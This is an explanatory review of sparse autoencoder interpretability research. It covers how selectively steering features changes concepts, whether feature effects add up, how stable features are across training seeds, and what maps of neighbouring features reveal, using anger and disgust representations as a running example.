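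The four concepts are independent by default. To create a correlation, Mueller and colleagues added more sentences that were both scientific and positive to the training data. They tried correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 between the two labels, but always tested on uncorrelated sentences. They also repeated the detection experiment with a correlation between past tense and passive voice.

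The correlated sentences were used to train only the SAEs and the probes, not the language models (Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M). If the results change with the correlation, the cause must therefore be the SAE or the probe, not how the model stores its concepts. The emotion study cannot separate these causes, because anger and disgust occur together in the texts used to train both the model and the SAE.

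Mueller and colleagues trained ReLU and TopK SAEs and two less common types, *SpADE* and the *sparse shift autoencoder* (SSAE). SpADE activates a feature according to the distance between the model's activation and a learned point. An SSAE learns from the difference between the activations for two sentences, so that each feature should capture one change, such as from present to past tense. For comparison, they used public dictionaries trained on ordinary text and linear probes trained with the correct labels.

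### How well features detect the concepts

For each of the four concepts, the main detection measure uses the feature whose strength correlates best with the concept's label on the training sentences. It then averages the four correlations between these features and their labels on the test sentences. The average is 1 only if each label has a feature that tracks it perfectly.

The linear probes predicted their own labels almost perfectly and the other concepts' labels no better than chance. The models' activations therefore contain the information needed to separate the concepts. The SAEs' best features tracked the labels less well than the probes did, at least up to a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. SSAEs and TopK SAEs came closest to the probes. The public dictionaries did about as well as the best of the SAEs trained on the artificial sentences, and much better on past tense.

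The average scores for probes and SpADE were stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond it. The average for SSAEs was stable even at a correlation of 1, where every scientific sentence is positive and every positive one is scientific. The labels "science" and "positive" together make up only about 15% of the average, because the measure averages over labels and then over concepts. Both labels could therefore become much harder to detect without lowering the average by much.

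Four further measures show where the SAEs fall short of the ideal:

- *Disentanglement* is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept.
- *Completeness* is high if a single feature is enough to predict each concept.
- *Informativeness* is the accuracy of a probe that can use the whole list of features.
- *Explicitness* is high if a very simple probe is already accurate.

The SAEs scored well on every measure except completeness. Most features respond to one concept, but each concept is spread over many features, as in feature splitting. When probes were limited to a set number of features, they generally needed about 10 to approach their best performance, and with the ReLU dictionaries performance had not levelled off at 50.

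By these measures, the dictionaries look like good lists of concepts. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature might affect its own concept too little, but they did not expect it to affect other concepts much.

### Steering one concept at a time

For each label, Mueller and colleagues took the feature that correlated best with it and set its strength to five times its highest value on the training sentences. They kept the part of the activation that the SAE could not rebuild, so any change came from the steering. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure how each label's logit changed.

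Let Δ(i, j) be the change in the logit of label j after steering the best feature for label i. The *selectivity* of that feature is

selectivity(i) = |Δ(i, i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(i, j)|

where the sum runs over the labels of all other concepts. For "science" these are the two voices, two tenses and three sentiments, but not "news" or "fantasy". The *independence* of a label compares the same intended effect with the effects that other concepts' features have on that label:

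independence(i) = |Δ(i, i)| / Σⱼ |Δ(j, i)|

Selectivity is low if the science feature changes many other labels, and independence is low if many other features change the "science" label. The table gives the averages, with the highest single score in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M, independence | Pythia-70M, selectivity | Gemma-2-2B, independence | Gemma-2-2B, selectivity |
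|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

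Selectivity is the ratio of the intended effect to the sum of all the side effects, not a percentage, so a score of 1 means the two are equal. At 0.3, the side effects add up to 3.3 times the intended effect. If a science feature's side effects were spread evenly over the seven other labels, each would be nearly half as large as the effect on "science". A feature that changed all eight labels equally would score 1/7, or 0.14, so even the ReLU features favour their own concept, though not by much. The measure is rather strict, since a shift from active to passive voice can count twice, once for each label.

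The TopK features are clearly more selective than the ReLU features. This may be partly because the ReLU dictionaries in this experiment were hardly sparse. In Gemma-2-2B, about half of their features were active at once, compared with 0.6% for TopK and 0.4% for the public dictionary. The ReLU results are therefore weak evidence about the dictionaries that researchers normally use. But sparsity cannot fully explain the difference, because the SSAEs for Pythia-70M had only about 1% of their features active and still averaged 0.29 at the lower correlation.

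Average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons, so a stronger correlation between concepts did not consistently make the side effects worse. Side effects do get worse with correlation when hedging mixes two concepts into one feature, but this result does not rule out hedging, because Mueller and colleagues correlated only one pair of labels and the average covers them all. It does show that large side effects can occur when the concepts are almost independent in the SAE's training data. Some of these effects may come from what the language model learned earlier. For instance, scientific writing often uses the passive voice, so pushing a model towards science might make the passive more likely.

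Steering strength is another possible cause. At five times its highest normal value, a feature may push the activation well outside the range in which the final probe is reliable. Repeating the selectivity test at normal strengths would show how much this matters.

Mueller and colleagues also selected features by their estimated effect on the final probe, because a feature that responds to a concept in the input may not be the one that controls that concept in the output. Steering these features generally changed the logits much more, but selectivity was slightly lower.

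### Effects that add up but still spill over

If steering the science feature also changes sentiment, the science and sentiment features may be interacting. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features separately, adding the two changes, and comparing the total with the effect of steering both at once. The total predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. They call features whose effects add up in this way *disjoint*.

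A small example shows how two features can have separate directions, no interaction and side effects all at the same time. Suppose that the science feature has direction (1, 0) and the positive feature has direction (0, 1). The later layers read "science" along (1, 0.25) and "positive" along (0.4, 0.75). If everything after the edit is linear, adding a feature with strength a and direction d changes the logit of a concept with reading direction w by

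Δ = a (w · d)

With each feature at strength 2, the changes are as follows.

| Feature steered | Change in "science" | Change in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both, predicted by adding | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Both, measured | 2.5 | 2.3 |

The two features are at right angles, and the prediction is exact, so there is no interaction. But steering the science feature still makes the text more positive, because the model's reading direction for "positive" has a component along the science feature. To avoid this side effect, the science feature would have to be at right angles to that reading direction. SAE training doesn't ensure this, because the loss has no term for what the later layers do.

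If the science feature also changed each of the other six labels by 0.8, its selectivity would fall to 2.0 / (7 × 0.8), or 0.36, close to several of the averages in the experiment.

The example also shows why a feature that detects one concept well can still change others. Detection measures depend only on when a feature fires, while its effect depends on its decoder direction and on later layers. The feature for "short" that absorbed "starts with S" is a natural case, since it seems very specific but also affects spelling.

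### Predicting the joint effect of many features

Mueller and colleagues steered features two at a time. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested larger combinations. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed random subsets of them, measuring the model's answer each time. They used 256 subsets to fit a simple model of the answer and another 128 to test it. In its simplest form, the model gives each retained feature i a fixed effect θᵢ:

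g = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ

A pairwise version adds a term θᵢⱼ for each pair of features that are both present. Suppose two features each raise the score for "anger" by 1.0, but together raise it by only 1.4 because they carry much the same information. The pairwise term is then −0.6.

Ma and colleagues tested three language models on six tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and recalling facts. At the main layers, the simple sum left between 1.5% and 8% of the variance unexplained in a typical prompt. Adding pairwise terms improved the ranking of new combinations in all 18 settings. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from an already high 0.978 to 0.996.

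The sum was usually less accurate in earlier layers. For factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, it left 28% of the variance unexplained at layer 8 and 9% at layer 27. Ma and colleagues proved that adding works exactly if everything after the edit is linear, apart from a constant. A later edit leaves fewer layers for nonlinear computation. The choice of directions also matters, because SAE features combine more simply than arbitrary directions do. When the SAE's directions were replaced with random rotations of them, keeping the same space and the same total, the sum left more variance unexplained in all 18 settings.

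A steering experiment by Ma and colleagues gave a very different result. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of 16 layers, and measured the model's accuracy under 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. Adding the directions' separate effects left 64% of the variance in accuracy unexplained. Including pairwise terms still left 39% unexplained, though it raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

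This contradicts the near-perfect additivity that Mueller and colleagues found less than it may seem. With features from a single layer, simple sums explained 92% to 98.5% of the variance, close to their R² of 0.98. Sixteen features also form 120 pairs, so many weak interactions can add up to a noticeable effect. In the exam experiment, each edit changes the activations that edits in later layers act on. Answers are also scored as right or wrong, so a direction may not change the score until another has brought the right answer close to being chosen. Mueller and colleagues measured changes with a linear probe, which has no such threshold.

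The size of the edits is a less convincing explanation. Halving the amount removed made the effects more additive in eight of nine settings, but Mueller and colleagues found additivity with strengths of up to five times a feature's maximum. Their R² may also slightly overstate the additivity, because it pools strengths that differ by a factor of 50. Most of the variation then comes from steering harder, so a modest interaction would hardly lower R².

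### The same feature in different contexts

Even a single feature's effect can vary from one text to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same feature in many contexts and checked whether the resulting vectors of changes across all logits pointed in the same direction. Suppose that removing a feature lowers the "anger" logit by 0.6 and the "disgust" logit by 0.4 on one text, but by 0.1 and 0.7 on another. For these two logits alone, the cosine between the two texts' changes is 0.67. A feature with one consistent effect would have cosines close to 1 for nearly every pair of contexts.

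Hoang and colleagues examined three dictionaries for the middle of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. Some of the features they selected help the model recall which country a city is in. Among those active in enough contexts to judge, very few had one consistent effect direction: 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU dictionary, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK dictionary and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka dictionary. More had effects that varied within a few dimensions, from 14% in the ReLU dictionary to 36% in the TopK dictionary.

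Features for copying and rule-following had less consistent effects overall. Of 239, 3 had a single effect direction and another 3 had effects that varied within a few dimensions. This makes sense because a feature that helps the model copy a word should promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. The model can still depend on such features. In one task, it had to find certain trigger words in a list and answer with the label those words had in earlier examples. Ablating nine features of the TopK dictionary cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

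Despite these results, many features could still have a predictable effect on a particular answer, because a change over the whole vocabulary can point in many directions while the difference between two words remains stable. If removing a feature always lowered the logit for "anger" by 0.2 more than the logit for "disgust", the feature would reliably favour anger, whatever its removal did to the other logits. To find such features, researchers would have to measure the effect on that difference separately in many texts. If they only took the average, a feature that favours anger in half of the texts and disgust in the other half would appear to favour neither.

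### Off-target changes in radiology reports

Side effects also occur in free text, where nobody has a complete list of labels. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features on the model's middle layer, had GPT-4o describe what activates each feature, and tested how well the descriptions predicted activity on new examples. Only 288 features (1.8%) reached an F1 above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, which is roughly the score expected from guessing.

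Bouzid and colleagues chose features that were easy to interpret and tested steering with them on 7,906 X-ray studies. They added ten times a feature's direction to the activation at every token. A language model then compared the reports written with and without steering, giving one score for changes related to the feature's description and another for all other significant changes.

After steering, some reports changed only as intended, some also changed elsewhere, some changed only elsewhere, and some did not change at all. Success depended on the feature, and Bouzid and colleagues call the overall results mixed. Even for the clearest features in the dictionary, then, a description that accurately predicts when a feature fires does not reliably predict what steering with it will do. The judge's scores are less exact than logits, but they can reveal side effects that researchers did not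 think to look for, such as an unrelated finding disappearing from the report.

### Anger features that change "disgust"

Suppose that a feature fires only when a text expresses anger, and that ablating it lowers the score for "anger" by 0.6 and the score for "disgust" by 0.4. The drop in "disgust" could mean that the feature represents both emotions, or it could be a side effect of the kind Mueller and colleagues found. If the scores for "fear" and "sadness" also fall by about 0.4, the feature supports unpleasant emotions in general and has no special link with disgust.

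Like an anger feature that hedging has mixed with disgust, such a feature could count as shared in the emotion study even though it never responds to disgust. Repeating the selection on texts that express disgust without anger would remove such features because they would not fire there.

A Jaccard index of zero would not rule out confusion either, even without absorption. In the example with science and sentiment, the two features do not overlap, but each still changes both labels.

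The harm from a side effect depends on the kind of edit. Mueller and colleagues set a feature to a high value on every sentence, whether or not its concept was present. Shu and colleagues multiplied the features' existing strengths, so amplifying disgust features could do little damage on texts where they rarely fire, however much they affect other logits. Good detection can thus limit the harm from poor selectivity, but only if the edit leaves inactive features unchanged.

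Researchers could apply Mueller and colleagues' design to emotions. A grammar could generate short accounts in which anger and disgust vary independently, with insults or broken promises for anger and spoiled food or bad smells for disgust. Researchers could then train SAEs on the same language model, using collections of accounts in which the two emotions have a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. If the overlap grew with the correlation, it would come at least partly from the SAE. If it were just as large at zero correlation, it would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from the model. Offensive conduct would be harder to include, because an event that provokes both emotions cannot be assigned to only one of them.

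Joint effects matter for any attempt to remove the overlap. Adding up the contributions of separate features, as in the tablecloth example, is a fair approximation for a few features in one late layer. It is less reliable for the features that anger and disgust share in Gemma-2-2B, because these probably lie in several layers. Ablating the eight features one at a time could have little effect even if ablating them all at once would change the answer.

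## Maps of neighbouring features: what closeness in a dictionary shows

Researchers often explore a dictionary as a map on which related concepts lie close together. They must choose how to define the map's points, the links between them and, if the map is plotted, the distances, so two maps of the same language model can place anger and disgust quite differently.

### Feature neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

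In 2024, Templeton and colleagues explored the neighbourhoods of several features in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They measured closeness by the cosine between feature directions and published an interactive plot of these neighbourhoods.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that the features close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included ones for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and features for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. The paper concludes that distance between directions "maps roughly onto relatedness in concept space".

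The neighbourhood of an immunology feature had clusters for weakened immune systems, specific diseases and the microscopic parts of the immune system. A cluster far from these was about immunity in law and society. Legal immunity has little to do with the immune system, so some features are probably neighbours because their concepts share a word or a metaphor.

The neighbourhoods also changed with the size of the dictionary. A single San Francisco feature in the dictionary of 1 million features became two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. Only the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features near the bridge feature.

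These neighbourhoods are useful for exploring a dictionary, but they are weak evidence that nearby features are generally related. Templeton and colleagues describe only three in detail, and they judge relatedness by reading what the features respond to. A stronger test would need many features and a measure of relatedness that does not depend on a reader's judgement.

### Features that fire in the same documents

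In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used firing as this measure. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features fired in each block of 256 tokens. They then grouped features that tended to fire in the same blocks, without using the features' directions. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split into one for dialogue and other short texts and one for scientific papers.

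Features in the same group also tended to have similar directions. Li and colleagues grouped the features again by cosine similarity, and the two groupings matched 954 standard deviations better than chance. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction, and it performed 74 standard deviations better than chance.

These figures rule out chance, but they do not measure how strongly the similarity between features' directions is related to how often the features fire together. With thousands of features, even a moderate relationship can be many standard deviations from chance. The groups are also very broad, so a dictionary can separate code from English prose without placing anger and disgust correctly within the English part.

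The 256-token blocks also affect the map. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" never fire on the same token, but they often fire within the same block. Similarly, an angry quarrel and a revolting meal on the same page of a novel would link the features for anger and disgust, even if no character felt both.

Li and colleagues do not explain why the structure forms. One possible reason is compression, which gave similar directions to words that occur together in the networks trained on Wikipedia words.

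### The points change with the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If its dictionary listed the model's real concepts, a different seed should produce nearly the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the random seed makes a large difference to which features an SAE learns. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with cosines of at least 0.7.

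In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between different seeds. In dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries.

Many features without a partner were still meaningful. For instance, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to something else. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable features.

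The proportion of shared features fell as dictionaries grew wider and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched between seeds in an SAE with only 15 features. A dictionary this small is much more reproducible, but has too few features for a detailed map.

The type of SAE matters as well. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. They counted a feature as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a feature with a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also tested other types of SAE, all with 16,384 features, about the same width as the Gemma SAEs in the emotion study.

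| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, perhaps partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Removing the unstable features also did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even after an adjustment for how rarely they fire. But even after 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of the features in the TopK dictionaries were still unstable.

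The emotion study's Gemma 2 dictionaries come from Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in this collection started from the same seed. The estimate that anger and disgust share eight features in Gemma-2-2B therefore comes from a single seed, and nobody knows how much it would change with another.

### Links depend on the measure

A link between two features can mean that they have similar directions, fire together or share effects. Two features may be linked in one of these ways but not the others. Even within one kind of link, the choice of formula can change which features look closest.

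Li and colleagues tried five formulas for measuring how much two features fire together. Two were the Jaccard index and phi. The *Dice coefficient* is twice the number of blocks where both features fire, divided by the sum of the number of blocks where each fires. The *overlap coefficient* is the number of blocks where both fire, divided by the number where the rarer feature fires. *Simple matching* is the proportion of blocks where both features fire or neither does. The table gives all five values for invented pairs of features in 1,000 blocks.

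| Blocks with each feature | Blocks with both | Jaccard | Dice | Overlap | Simple matching | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 50 and 50 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.005 |

The overlap coefficient ranks as closest the pair in which the rarer feature always accompanies the common one. Simple matching ranks the pair that never fires together as closest, because both features are so rare that they are usually absent at the same time. The other three formulas rank the pair with 25 shared blocks as closest. All five formulas identified the group for code and mathematics in Li and colleagues' data, but they divided the remaining features differently. Phi agreed best with the features' directions.

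Directions can also be similar for reasons other than meaning. Li and colleagues looked for regular relations between words, such as the step from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern. In the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, the two steps did not line up well, partly because the words' activations differed mainly by word length. The steps lined up much better after they kept only the directions that best separated the relations they were looking for. This selection would have improved the alignment in any case, but word length is clearly a possible source of false neighbours.

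Linking features by their effects requires a fixed set of texts, because a feature's effects vary with context. This method may also join features that a map based on when they fire keeps apart.

### Distances on a flat page

Two directions of length 1 are separated by a distance of

distance = √(2 − 2 cos)

Two feature directions of unit length are 1.41 apart if they are at right angles. If their cosine is 0.3, which is high for two features in a large dictionary, they are 1.18 apart, only 16% less. Most features are therefore about equally far from one another. This is possible in a space with thousands of dimensions, but on a flat page no more than three points can all be the same distance apart, so any plot of a dictionary has to distort most of its distances.

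The two usual plotting methods, t-SNE and UMAP, keep close neighbours close and push other points apart. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains that they are designed to preserve which points are neighbours, not how far apart they are. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, so its clusters look tighter. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the relative positions and sizes of clusters in such plots may not match those in the original space.

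A wide gap between anger and disgust on a UMAP plot is therefore not evidence that they are far apart in the model. The cosines behind the plot do not have this problem. Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by cosine, and Li and colleagues ran their tests on the full directions, so their main findings do not depend on the plots.

### Concepts that one type of SAE cannot isolate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each type of SAE can find only concepts of a certain shape. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else.

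Suppose a model represents anger as a position on a line, with calm texts at 0, annoyed texts at 1 and furious texts at 3. A feature that fires above 2 isolates fury. But no feature with a single threshold isolates annoyance, because one that fires above 0.5 also fires on furious texts, and one that fires below 2 also fires on calm texts. The map would have a point for fury but none for annoyance alone, although the model represents both.

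A TopK SAE keeps only the k features with the highest activations. This gives features more flexible boundaries, which suit concepts that differ in direction. But the SAE uses k features for every input, however simple or complex the concept is.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a cluster perfectly (an F1 of 1) when a straight line could separate it from the others, but their F1 stayed below about 0.5 when no line could. In another test, on clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

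Hindupur and colleagues designed the distance-based SpADE to avoid both limits. It identified both kinds of cluster perfectly. In a test on an image model, its best features were also the most specific for all ten classes. However, SpADE assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and the tests used only concepts that exclude one another, whereas anger and disgust can occur together. In Mueller and colleagues' controlled sentences, which combined several concepts, TopK features tracked the labels more closely than SpADE features.

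The SAEs may still represent the missing concepts through combinations of features. If one ReLU feature fired above 0.5 and another above 2, annoyed texts would be those on which only the first fired. But someone reading the dictionary one point at a time would not find annoyance.

### A map of 171 emotions without an SAE

Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing the concepts themselves. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose 171 emotion words to study in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, they had the model write stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They instructed it not to use the word or its direct synonyms.

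Sofroniew and colleagues ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards. If mₑ is the average for emotion e, and m̄ is the average over all the emotions, the emotion's vector is

vₑ = mₑ − m̄

They then removed the main directions along which the model's activations varied in neutral dialogues. They did not use an SAE, so hedging, absorption and the choice of SAE seed cannot have affected the result.

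When they divided the vectors into ten clusters, "angry" and "disgusted" fell into different ones. "Angry" was in a cluster of 25 words, along with "furious", "contemptuous" and "scornful". "Disgusted" was in a cluster of 41, along with "horrified", "shocked" and "afraid". This could be because disgust can mean moral contempt, which is close to anger, or physical revulsion, which is close to horror.

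The clusters are not enough to show that the model keeps anger and disgust far apart. They were made with *k-means*, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, so two vectors on either side of a boundary can be closer to each other than to most of their own cluster. Some groupings are also odd. "Vengeful" is in a cluster with "proud", not with "angry", and "amazed" is in the one named "Fear and Overwhelm". The cosine between the "angry" and "disgusted" vectors would better measure how close they are.

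Even without an SAE, mixed emotions in the stories would still affect that cosine. Suppose the model stores anger and disgust at right angles, but a quarter of the disgust stories also make the character equally angry. The average for disgust then contains a quarter as much anger as disgust, and its cosine with anger is 0.25/√(1 + 0.25²), or about 0.24.

The overall arrangement of the vectors resembles human judgements of emotions. The direction along which the vectors vary most accounts for 26% of their variance and runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. Another accounts for 15% and runs from calm to intense ones. For the 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study, positions along the first direction correlated with ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and positions along the second correlated with ratings of intensity at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising,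 and thought a much simpler model of word meanings might produce a similar arrangement.

We also learn little about anger and disgust from the resemblance. Both are unpleasant and often intense, as is fear, so these two scales would place all three close together even if the model distinguished them perfectly. Much of the difference between them would have to lie in the other 59% of the variance.

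Steering with the vectors gave another set of links. When the question was how "he" feels, steering towards an emotion raised the probability of the matching word and lowered the probability of the others. Steering also raised the probability of some related words when the question was how the model feels. For example, the "desperate" vector made "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous" more likely, although the vectors for these words fall into three different clusters.

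### Regions that reappear with a new seed

A map could still be reliable at a larger scale if dictionaries trained from different seeds divided the same region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence of this. Individual unstable features hardly ever reappeared in other dictionaries, but the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also described the unstable features of other dictionaries well.

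An experiment with artificial data shows how SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features. Of 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. If a model represented upsetting events in a plane, one seed might produce features for anger and disgust, and another features for unpleasantness and blame. Bhalla and colleagues recommend interpreting groups of features together, because a single concept can be spread over many neighbours.

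However, the region in GPT-2 was far larger than a neighbourhood of emotions. The unstable features effectively used about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, or more than 450. Even though this large region reappears, a small region for unpleasant emotions might not. To test this, researchers could train several SAEs on the same layer, collect the features closest to anger and disgust in each, and compare the spaces they span.

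In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that features with close neighbours were more likely to reappear across training runs with different random seeds. They had expected isolated features to be the most reproducible, since every run would have to learn them. In a dictionary for the small model Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable feature had a closer neighbour than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. For GPT-2, the figure was about 70%.

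A feature in a dense neighbourhood is more likely to be found again than an isolated one. A crowded region might offer more chances of a false match, but this does not seem to explain the result, because the matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, whereas the next-best matches had almost none. The result does not show that each feature in a dense neighbourhood stands for a separate concept.

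There is also some evidence that different language models arrange their features in similar ways, though how similar depends on the subject matter (*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

### Reading anger and disgust on a map

Maps are most useful for finding features to test. For example, a researcher could start from one of Shu and colleagues' features for spoiled food, list the twenty features with the most similar directions and check which of them fire on other disgusting events. This takes very little computation, and a misleading neighbour does no harm because the researcher would reject it after the test.

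A concept's absence from the map is much less informative. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. About 65% of their largest dictionary's 34 million features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features.

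The model may also represent a concept through a combination of features. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. Similarly, a dictionary with no feature for moral disgust might represent it through features for revulsion and wrongdoing.

Finally, two close points are not evidence that the model confuses the concepts. A model can distinguish any two different directions by reading along the difference between them. If both directions have length 1, each concept lies on its own side of the midpoint, at a distance of

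margin = √((1 − cos) / 2)

The margin is 0.71 for two directions at right angles and 0.32 for two with a cosine of 0.8. A model with little noise could still tell the closer pair apart every time, but less than half as much noise would cause a mistake. Whether anger and disgust are close enough for this to matter depends on how much the model's activations vary between texts, which a map of feature directions does not show.
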